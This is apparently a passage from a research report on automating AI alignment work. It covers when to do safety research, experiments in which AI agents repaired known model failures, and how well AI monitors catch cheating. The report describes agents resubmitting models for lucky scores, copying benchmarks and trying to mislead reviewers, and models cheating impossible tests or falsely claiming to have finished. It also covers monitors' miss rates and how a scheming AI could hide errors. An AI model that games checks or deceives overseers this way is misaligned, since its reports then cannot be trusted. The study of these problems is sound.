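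**Can people agree on whether it worked?** People can use a test score to settle whether a measured behaviour has become less common, if the test is sound. Anthropic had such scores when Claude Sonnet 5 repaired known failures in a stronger model. There is no agreed test for whether a far more capable system is trustworthy. A system that behaves well might be safe, or it might have learned what its examiners want to see. Even a child's reading is easier to judge, because a teacher can ask the child to read a page aloud.

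The difficulty of testing has held back vaccines too. Yaqub (2015) studied why some diseases have vaccines and others, such as HIV, don't. He found that much of the difference depended on whether researchers could learn directly from tests on people and indirectly from tests on animals. Researchers can't deliberately infect volunteers with HIV to see whether a vaccine protects them. Similarly, AI researchers can't safely build a dangerous superintelligence to test their methods on, so they have to study weaker models and hope that the results carry over.

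**Is there already a technique to improve?** When developers can measure a failure, they routinely train the model on examples and feedback, test it, and train it again. AI agents can quickly try many variations of this process. According to Hubinger, Anthropic has no comparable method for superintelligence.

Supporters could answer that today's routine methods are already the technical fix, and that each generation of AI will improve them enough to align the next. This would turn a very hard problem into a series of manageable ones, provided the methods keep working as systems become more capable. If they stop working at some point, researchers will have spent their time perfecting methods that no longer apply, and may not notice. Much of the disagreement about the plan is about which outcome is more likely.

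A better objection to using the rules here is that they describe research done at human speed. Sarewitz and Nelson expect a programme that doesn't meet them to succeed only in the long term, with a significant chance of failure. If AI systems can do decades of research in a year, success may not take very long. But faster research helps much less if nobody can tell good results from bad ones. It isn't obvious that doing a century of reading research in one year would have settled how to teach reading.

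The rules give a developer good reason to expect automated research to help with failures it can measure, but much less reason to plan on having a trustworthy superintelligence by a certain date. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is for an automated researcher. A government that treated it as a deadline for solving alignment would be assuming that alignment is a problem like developing a vaccine, when it is more like teaching children to read.

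### If restraint is impossible

Someone could accept all this and still favour a technical fix. Slowing AI development worldwide would require rival companies and governments to reach an agreement that each could gain by breaking, and to keep it for as long as the danger lasted. If that is hopeless, a technical fix is worth trying even if it is unlikely to work.

A technical solution can also spread without an agreement. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* makes this argument for clean energy. In climate negotiations, each country tries to leave as much of the burden as possible to the others. If clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuels, every country will want it and there will be no burden to share. In the same way, companies would probably adopt an alignment technique without a treaty if it cost little and made their models more useful. If it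 delayed each new model by six months, they would have a reason to skip it, and getting them to adopt it would require an agreement.

The strongest argument for the fix is that worldwide restraint is unrealistic, but this shows only that the research is worth doing. A patient with no other treatment may be right to try an experimental drug, but having no alternative doesn't make the drug more likely to work. Restraint also doesn't have to be worldwide to be useful. One company can delay a release, and one country can require licences. And if governments don't seek an agreement because they expect a fix, their inaction will make agreement look even less realistic.

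### Who decides that the fix is good enough?

Even a successful technical fix leaves open how much risk is acceptable. In the dangerous valley, a developer accepts a much higher risk than society would. Better research could measure that risk more accurately, but engineers can't decide on technical grounds alone whether the developer's limit or society's should apply.

Sarewitz made a similar point about the COVID-19 pandemic in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology). He called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar", because their benefits are so clear that people with competing interests can agree to use them. Limiting restaurants to a quarter of their capacity is different, because someone has to decide what counts as safe. Experts can propose a number, but people will accept it only if they trust the institutions behind it. Deciding whether to rely on a much stronger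 AI system is more like setting that limit than using a vaccine.

Weinberg's career shows how much such decisions depend on institutions. Johnston writes that he lost his post at Oak Ridge in 1973 because he had publicly criticised the safety of nuclear reactors. He later proposed putting reactors in guarded "nuclear parks" far from cities, under a permanent "nuclear priesthood" of specialists. By then he was asking for large changes in society to make the technology he favoured safe.

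An AI company that relies on automated safety research needs people who can say the results aren't good enough without losing their jobs. In the 1960s, Weinberg worried about leaving important judgements to experts whose work the public couldn't follow. He suggested setting up two competing institutes, like America's rival weapons laboratories, which "keep each other honest". AI companies could also check one another's safety research, but they would first have to agree to share it and act on the findings.

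## Postponing safety work until AI can do it more cheaply

If AI will soon do a year's research in a few weeks, safety researchers may question whether to do that research themselves now. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* quotes people who say that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", and that most work done now is marginal. It suggests that people who say this are probably short of ideas, but concedes that the reasoning has some logic.

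The argument for waiting is easiest to accept outside AI safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed it up dramatically, searching for new drugs without AI helps patients only until the AI arrives, because the AI's discoveries will then far outnumber the earlier ones.

Waiting for better AI tools saves labour, but it doesn't get the work done sooner. Suppose a task would take one researcher eight years with today's tools, and new tools double her speed every year. If she starts now and adopts each new tool, she finishes in just over three years. If she waits two years, she finishes after three and a half, having worked for only a year and a half. Waiting delays the result by four and a half months and frees about 20 months of her time. This is worthwhile if she has something better to do with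 those months and nobody needs the result before the later date.

### How much research AI could do in a few months

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much alignment research a cautious group of developers could get from AI in a short time. He imagined a group that keeps a lead of a few months over its rivals until any further advance would carry a serious risk of AI taking over. The group then stops making its systems more powerful and uses them for alignment research until its rivals catch up.

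His calculation runs as follows:

1. The group trains a language model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of early 2023. If the chips run at half their top speed, that is enough for a model with about 11 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
2. After training, the group uses the same chips to run copies of the model. Together the copies produce about 23 million tokens a second, a token being a short piece of text such as part of a word.
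3. Finnveden assumes that 100 tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. At any moment, the copies are then doing the work of 230,000 people.
4. Each copy produces about 50 tokens a second, and he assumes that ten copies can share one researcher's work. A team of ten therefore does five seconds of research every second. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of research in a month.

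Each team uses 500 tokens a second, so there should be about 46,000 teams, but Finnveden gives 15,000. He seems to have divided 230,000 by 15, which already includes the longer working day, instead of 5. Even his lower figure amounts to almost 19,000 years of research for every month of the group's lead. With a thousand times as much training compute and a training run of four months, he gets 1.5 million researchers instead of 15,000.

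The result depends heavily on the number in the third step, which Finnveden says he more or less made up. If it takes 1,000 tokens to match a second of human research, the output falls to a tenth. AI systems also have different strengths from people, so they may take over some tasks long before others.

Human supervision could slow the research much more. Suppose a project normally takes ten months, and people have to spend one of them checking the work. If AI does the other nine months of work 15 times as fast, that part takes 18 days. The whole project still takes more than a month and a half, and adding more copies of the AI can't bring it below the month spent checking.

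More copies also do little for research in which each step depends on the one before. A group with a three-month lead gets at most 45 months of such work, however many teams it runs, and less if the teams have to wait for experiments.

The group could also suddenly lose its lead if someone stole the model. It might need to sell access to the model to pay for training, which would probably reveal something about how to build it. And it would have to recognise the right moment to stop and then stop, a very large commitment for a company.

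Finnveden thought that anyone who wanted the plan to work should do a lot of alignment research in advance rather than wait, because how much AI labour the group can safely use depends on how well it has prepared. He also thought it would be much safer to slow down collectively than to rely on a burst of research at the end.

### Early work and late work

The question of when to do safety work is older than current plans to automate it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when people should do different kinds of work to reduce the risk of disasters that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

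Work done later benefits from better information. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that she chose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord calls this problem "nearsightedness". He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

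Early work is more valuable when it changes a field's direction or builds its capacity. A field heading the wrong way gains more from an early correction. Early training brings benefits over more years, and an hour of recruiting might yield a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought early work of this kind could be ten times as valuable as the same labour later.

Some research also needs an early start because it has many stages that must be done in order. Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He also wanted some specific research done early, partly to find out whether a risk was real and partly to give the field credibility.

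He was planning for a long wait, using surveys that put a 50% chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated researcher in about 17 months. A new student could not train, do research and teach others in that time, so the case for building up the field first is weaker than it was. Nearsightedness is probably less of a problem too, because researchers can already experiment on models that may resemble the ones they will have to rely on.

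Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added that nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it comes soon, only the people already working on its safety can help. An extra year of work therefore makes a bigger difference in that case than if AI comes late and many people have time to work on its safety.

He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work done by the deadline.

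Let S be the case where AI comes soon and L the case where it comes later. The value of an extra year of work aimed at S, divided by the value of one aimed at L, is

(p<sub>S</sub>/p<sub>L</sub>) × (n<sub>S</sub>/n<sub>L</sub>) × (r<sub>L</sub>/r<sub>S</sub>).

Here p is the probability of each case and n is how relevant today's work would be to it. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, which implies that work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely.

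This assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. In a second model, where early work attracts more work and the field keeps growing exponentially, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. His colleagues' estimates varied widely enough for one person's numbers to reverse the answer. Their estimates of r<sub>L</sub>/r<sub>S</sub>, for example, ranged from 1.4 to 30.

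Cotton-Barratt's "soon" meant within 20 years, but his first formula also applies to automated research. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives before AI can help with safety, and people will have done 1,000 researcher-years of safety work by then. In the other 80% of cases, AI helps in time and raises the total to 20,000. If today's work is equally relevant to both cases, an extra year aimed at the first is worth (0.2/0.8) × (20,000/1,000), or five times as much as one aimed at the second. So if AI is going to do a great deal of safety research, people should spend more of their own time on the possibility that AI's help comes too late.

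Spending is easier to postpone than labour, because a funder can invest money now and buy AI research with it later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work; why we should probably be spending more now* models how quickly charitable funders should spend. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, has since argued that nobody has enough evidence to know precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined work around that uncertainty.

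### What to do with the year before automation

A simple example shows what the argument for waiting does and doesn't justify. Suppose 100 researchers work on safety today. In a year, AI will multiply their output by 20, but they will have only three months to use it before much more dangerous systems arrive. There is a 50% chance that they can trust the AI's research, and if they can't, it is worth nothing. The expected output of those three months is

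100 × 20 × ¼ × 50% = 250 researcher-years,

compared with 100 from a year of ordinary research now.

The researchers can work this year and still use AI next year, for a total of 350. Doing nothing this year wouldn't make the three months any more productive, so the important choice is what to work on in the meantime.

They could spend the year on direct safety research, which adds 100 researcher-years. Or they could develop better ways to check the AI's work. If that raises the chance of trustworthy research from 50% to 70%, the expected output of the three months rises from 250 to 350, which also adds 100. The more AI multiplies research, the smaller the improvement in trust they need to match a year of direct research:

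| AI multiplies output by | Expected output in three months, at 50% trust | Rise in trust worth as much as a year of direct research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 researcher-years | 80 percentage points |
| 20 | 250 researcher-years | 20 percentage points |
| 100 | 1,250 researcher-years | 4 percentage points |

If AI multiplies output only by 5, direct research is the better choice, because matching it would require raising trust by 80 percentage points, which is impossible from 50%. With Finnveden's lower figure, three months would yield about 56,000 researcher-years, so raising trust by 0.2 percentage points would be worth more than the whole year of direct research.

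Delaying the dangerous systems also helps. With a multiplier of 20, a delay of about five weeks adds another 100 researcher-years, as much as the 100 researchers could produce in a year now.

But nobody knows how much a year of work would raise the chance that the AI can be trusted. If it raised the chance by only 5 percentage points, it would add 25 researcher-years, and direct research would be four times as valuable. The figure of 250 is also only an average, since the AI would produce either 500 useful researcher-years or none. Direct research is useful in both cases. A planner who has to be ready for the bad outcome, like a government that must meet its climate target even if carbon removal fails, would want some of both kinds of work.

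If AI will soon be able to do safety research cheaply, people have a good reason to change what they work on now. They would have a reason to do less only if they had nothing useful to do in the meantime.

### Work that can wait

A piece of safety work can wait if AI will soon do it much faster and nobody needs the result to use that AI safely. Some tests for deception can't wait, for example, even though AI may soon be very good at writing them, because a developer needs them before it can trust the AI to write the rest.

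Running experiments that someone else has designed is a good candidate for postponement. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) draws partly on internal evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over almost all such work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, and argued that the field should stop hiring and funding people mainly to do it. He thought mathematical and theoretical work might lag another 6 to 12 months behind. The six-month mark has now passed, and OpenAI reported in September that people still had to step in during more than half of its agents' longer successful tasks, so the change may be coming more slowly than he expected.

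MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, because they expect it to arrive late in a period of very rapid progress, when powerful AI will already be available to help. They still want a few people to become experts in it now.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* questions whether people should work directly on the problems that would remain even after developers solved alignment. Its suggested alternatives include building human-level AI assistants first and using them to solve the problems, and pausing frontier AI until people know how to solve them. Someone who doubts that research now will help can therefore still want more preventive measures, such as a pause.

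### Work that can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to a sceptic who would postpone almost all preparation for superintelligence. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other preparation will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. Even this sceptic doesn't postpone alignment work, because without it nobody could rely on superintelligence to help later.

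MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some other problems will arise too early for superintelligence to solve. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Superintelligence could not easily restore the balance of power afterwards, because the group would control the superintelligence.

Laws, treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and better AI may not speed this up much. AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to bargain over it. Elections and searches for a new chief executive also take time, so people who want more responsible leaders in charge when superintelligence arrives have to act beforehand.

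Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the AI race. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. They could agree in advance that the winner would share, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign such an agreement.

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar point about AI companies. Hobbhahn notes that a single improvement to hardware or physical security can take months or years, and that changing a company's culture from that of a start-up to something closer to a military's can take just as long. Safety teams may also need to win support in advance for large amounts of computing power, since everyone in the company will want it at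 the same time.

Developing ways to check research done by AI is the clearest example of work that people need to do in advance. Hobbhahn expects automated researchers to produce thousands of proposals, with little time for anyone to understand them. People will need measures of progress that an AI system can't easily game, and they will need to have thought about how a system might try to game them. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in a test proves little, so researchers need to detect or reduce that awareness before they rely on such tests.

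He also wants researchers to write detailed proposals now that they can hand to AI later. In fields where automation will help most, he thinks writing proposals may be a better use of their time than carrying them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend collecting specialised data and defining questions clearly, so that AI becomes useful sooner. They write that even a few months could make an enormous difference when progress is very fast.

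Hobbhahn expects AI to overtake almost all of this preparation eventually. He recommends it anyway, because a head start of a few months would let developers use each new system immediately to help make the next one safer. Early safety work also helps determine whether people can use AI's later help at all, whereas in the drug example the AI arrives whether or not anyone has searched by hand.

### Work that people disagree about

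It is less clear whether people can postpone work on the basic concepts. For example, researchers still don't agree on a definition of deceptive alignment (when a system pretends to be aligned) precise enough for a reliable test. Africa thinks this kind of work is the main bottleneck, and says that three of the five research programmes he considered still lack the right precise questions. AI can propose 20 definitions, but a person has to judge which captures the original worry. He expects AI to roughly double people's productivity on this work, with no larger jump before about September 2027.

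Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting help from AI. He would first automate research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use a huge amount of it to help automate conceptual research safely. If this works, some conceptual research can wait. But people would still need to understand the concepts well enough to recognise a good answer, so they couldn't leave all the conceptual research to AI.

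The same disagreement affects research on theories that may take decades to become useful. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues that short deadlines don't make this research worthless, because people could ask AIs to complete an unfinished theory. Without such theories, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study.

In reply, one reader accepted the idea but suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. He also warned that AI companies' leaders would decide what their AI systems worked on, so an unpopular theory might never get any attention. Another reader answered that outside researchers could use publicly available models, which have usually been nearly as good as the best ones. That would help less if companies kept their strongest models, or most of their computing power, for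 themselves.

Another reader estimated that short deadlines cut the value of long-term theory by a factor of ten, though this is only a guess, much like Ord's. Working on such theory takes time away from work on today's models or on policy, and a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction.

### Are people already postponing work?

There is little public evidence that researchers or funders are putting off safety work because they expect AI to do it. The clearest case is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that advanced AI could help build systems with verifiable safety guarantees. One part of the programme was to award £18 million to a non-profit, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

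ARIA (2025) had planned to pay a team to develop the AI capabilities its programme needed, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. By then it expected many of those capabilities "to come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than at the start, and ARIA would probably not have chosen any applicant.

ARIA then moved the programme's focus to mathematical tools for checking systems and to their use in cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. This fits the worked example well, because ARIA stopped paying for something it expected to get anyway and turned to ways of checking. However, it expected to get more capable AI, not finished safety research. The change also doesn't show whether ARIA will spend more or less on safety overall.

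The evidence that researchers are postponing safety work consists mostly of advice about which work to do first. Africa wants funders to stop paying mainly for routine experiments, and Hobbhahn wants some researchers to write proposals instead of carrying them out. Both recommend changing the order of the work, and neither recommends doing less of it. No survey appears to have measured how many researchers have followed such advice or have simply put projects off. Researchers rarely announce that they have decided not to start a project, so postponement could be more common than the public record suggests.

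## How reliable automated safety research is, and how its results can mislead

Leaving safety work to AI makes sense only if AI will do it well. In experiments so far, AI systems have been good at repairing failures that people already know how to measure. There is much less evidence about failures that nobody can measure yet. AI systems also still miss much of the cheating in one another's research.

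### Repairing ten known failures

The August 2026 study in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired a stronger model, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also contains a much larger set of experiments on weaker models. In these, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models that anyone can download:

| Failure | What the model does |
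|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that a user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
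| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. The agent had to finish the paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

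The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model is honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

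The researchers disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, college-level knowledge or following instructions. They hid one benchmark from the agents and used it to check whether the improvement was real. As a further check, they used Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the repaired models behaved better in almost all the Petri audits. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to matter a good deal. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

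The repair of the early Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence than these experiments on small models, where Petri was an independent test because nobody had used it to choose the winning method. In the repair, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so its 65% result is not an independent test. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

### The comparison with human researchers

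The study also recruited 28 people to propose fixes. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures.

On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

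The comparison favored the agents, because the people submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the winning score. In an invented example, 150 methods all deserve a score of 30, but random error moves each score up or down by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The best will score about 38 by luck alone.

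On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities. Some of those ideas might have worked after one round of changes. The study doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison. It suggests that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine the best ones.

Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents need little guidance in searching for a method, but people had already decided what counted as a failure and assembled the tests for it.

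### What "well-characterized" leaves out

The agents in the study worked only on failures that researchers can already measure. Without a benchmark or an automated audit, an agent has nothing to improve. Some failures may be so new, or so slight in today's models, that nobody has written a benchmark for them, but they could still become dangerous in a stronger model.

Even a good benchmark is only a stand-in for how a model behaves in real use. The researchers didn't test whether the repairs would last if a developer later trained the model heavily on other tasks. Each experiment used only half an hour of training, but a failure that appears only when an agent works alone for several days would take far longer to study. The researchers warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

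In an earlier Anthropic experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, nine copies of Claude beat two human researchers. That experiment also relied on a score that people had chosen. The winning method did not significantly improve a production model, so a high score on one problem may not carry over to other settings.

### Can AI catch cheating in research?

The August study flagged 39 of its 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case random variation gave it a better score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some did more than one of these. One agent reasoned that it could copy the form of a banned test and "defend it as a generic pressure pattern if I diversify the phrasings enough".

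Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and the study reported none of them as a winning method. But these are only the cases that AI monitors caught, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such monitors are. Its benchmark, HackBench, consists of 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. In each, the agent at some point games the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by training on the test questions. The agent cheated on its own in 41 transcripts. In the other 128, the researchers had an AI model insert the cheating into a real transcript so that they knew exactly where it was.

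The monitor has to name the commands that amount to cheating, and there are few to find. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is a cheat. Precision is the share of the commands a monitor names that really are cheating, and recall is the share of the cheating commands that it finds. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Averaged over the transcripts, some of the results were:

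| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| Muse Wonder | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37% | 33% | 32% |

Claude Opus 4.8, which found 55% of the cheating commands in HackBench, also confirmed suspected cheating in the August study, which is a good reason to treat 2.4% as a minimum. The 45% miss rate may not apply to the August study, because naming the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, most of the cheats in HackBench are artificial, and the August study used a special method for reading long transcripts in pieces.

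Li and colleagues also asked an agent to build benchmarks, a job that people did in the August study. The benchmarks tested research skills, such as judging whether a scientist's reply answers a reviewer's criticism. A good benchmark had to be both valid and difficult. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent built alone, 83 on one the agent built from a one-sentence human brief, and 66 on one the agent built from detailed instructions and sources that a person had chosen.

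A near-perfect score can mean that the model is good or that the test is bad. In one draft, the agent left the answers in files that the tested model could read. The score alone could not have revealed this mistake, but AI reviewers caught it. The result for the agent working alone comes from a single run, and more capable models may do better. But if an agent built safety tests as easy as these, an unsafe model could pass them.

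### Experiment, proof and judgement

Research is much easier to check when there is something to check it against. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge its quality.

What Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research is the easiest kind to check, because people only need to see whether a measurement improved. The August study is mostly of this kind. In "normal science", people also have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. He includes mathematics in this category because people can reliably check proofs.

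"Conceptual research" deals with questions that neither experiments nor proofs settle, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing about them. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research is normal science, which he is fairly optimistic about automating, but deciding whether a set of reassuring experiments justifies trusting a superintelligence is closer to conceptual research.

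AI can help people judge a piece of research, for instance by breaking the question into smaller ones. It is unclear how much this can help, and Carlsmith doubts that it would enable untrained online workers to judge new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. People can also evaluate the AI that did the research. If it does honest, careful work on problems where they can check the answer, they have some reason to trust it on problems where they can't.

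He takes some comfort that companies need to solve this problem anyway, because a company that wants AI to do biology, or to design better AI, has to be able to tell good work from bad. But the solution could come too late, when AI is already improving very fast. A developer also may not find out that a method for aligning a superintelligence doesn't work until it has lost the chance to try again, whereas if a method for making a model more capable doesn't work, the model performs badly and the developer tries something else.

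An AI's report that an argument has no gaps is especially hard to check. A researcher can usually confirm a gap that the AI points out, but she can't confirm that there are none without searching for them herself.

Automated safety research is harder to rely on if the AI is scheming, because it can then choose errors that people are unlikely to find, or hold back good ideas. Carlsmith thinks developers in this position should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If they do use a scheming AI, he is more confident in research they can check by experiment or proof.

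### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to deceive them. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear standard of success, and they worry about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is also systematically wrong. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can see whether there is a bus in a photograph, even though it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like.

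Alignment research includes at least two important tasks of this kind. One is judging how well a test in an artificial situation, or on a weaker model, predicts what a powerful AI would do if it could cause a real catastrophe. The other is combining many uncertain results into an overall assessment of how likely the next AI is to be scheming.

Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the aether, a medium they thought carried light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. Physicists could be wrong for decades without terrible consequences, but a developer that is wrong about a superintelligence may have less time to correct the mistake.

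Errors by AI could be harder to catch than human errors, partly because of how developers train it. They reward AI systems for work that people approve of, which discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. In an invented example, an AI makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes every kind of error that they catch:

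| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Errors that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| After training | 10 | 90 | 100 | 18 |

After training, the research contains half as many errors, but reviewers miss 82% of them, up from 50% before training. The number of errors they catch has therefore fallen by 82%, so they will probably think the research has improved much more than it has.

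AI may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers may not think to look for such errors. AI can produce far more research than people have time to read, and some arguments about superintelligence may be too hard for people to follow.

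Today's errors are often easy to spot. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People could recognise the cheating and the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. In research on an open question, they don't know in advance what an honest answer would look like.

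The argument so far rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Nobody has shown that AI-written alignment research contains more hidden errors than human research, and hidden errors are hard to count. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents projects that people have already completed but the agents have never seen, so that researchers can count the mistakes by comparing the agents' work with known answers.

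The tests that agents work towards could also contain hidden errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people defined the score and the agents tried to raise it. If agents start to define their own scores, one flawed definition will affect all the research that relies on it.

### Why ten papers can be worth fewer than four

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine their results badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one AI writing ten papers, each giving evidence that the AI's successor isn't scheming. Each paper is reassuring on its own, but all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

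They don't put numbers on this, but invented ones show how much it can matter. Suppose that people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper reports a different test. A successor that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each test with a probability of one half. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI passes all ten with a probability of

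(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024.

When the successor does pass all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming AI passes every one of them. The probability that a scheming AI passes all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability that the successor is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. That is roughly 90 times as high as the figure people would get by treating the papers as independent. A regulator that accepted a risk of up to 2% would approve the AI on the first figure and reject it on the second.

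| Papers, all reassuring | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming if all rely on one theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

Doubt about the theory makes little difference with one paper but accounts for nearly all the remaining risk with ten. The ten papers together provide less evidence than four independent ones would, and another 90 would add almost nothing. Using a second theory would help much more. If five of the ten papers relied on one theory and five on another, and each theory had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1.6%.

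Copies of one AI may be especially likely to produce similar ideas because they share the same training. In the August study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used one other family of techniques. Shared training isn't the only possible reason, since the agents had also read the same literature survey and one another's results, and human researchers also tend to follow popular approaches.

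A developer could use AI systems from several companies, along with methods that make different assumptions. But it would need to know which assumptions its papers share, and some may be hard to see. It could ask an AI to pick out a few key papers for people to study closely, but then it would have to trust the AI's choice. Bowkis and colleagues think engineers' methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another may help. They don't think existing methods for supervising AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, deal well enough with this problem.

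### From good results to less caution

An overconfident assessment does harm when someone acts on it. Guest and colleagues describe three ways alignment work can create a false sense of security.

The simplest way the results can mislead is by making people think a particular system is safer than it is. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. The people judging it thought it had succeeded.

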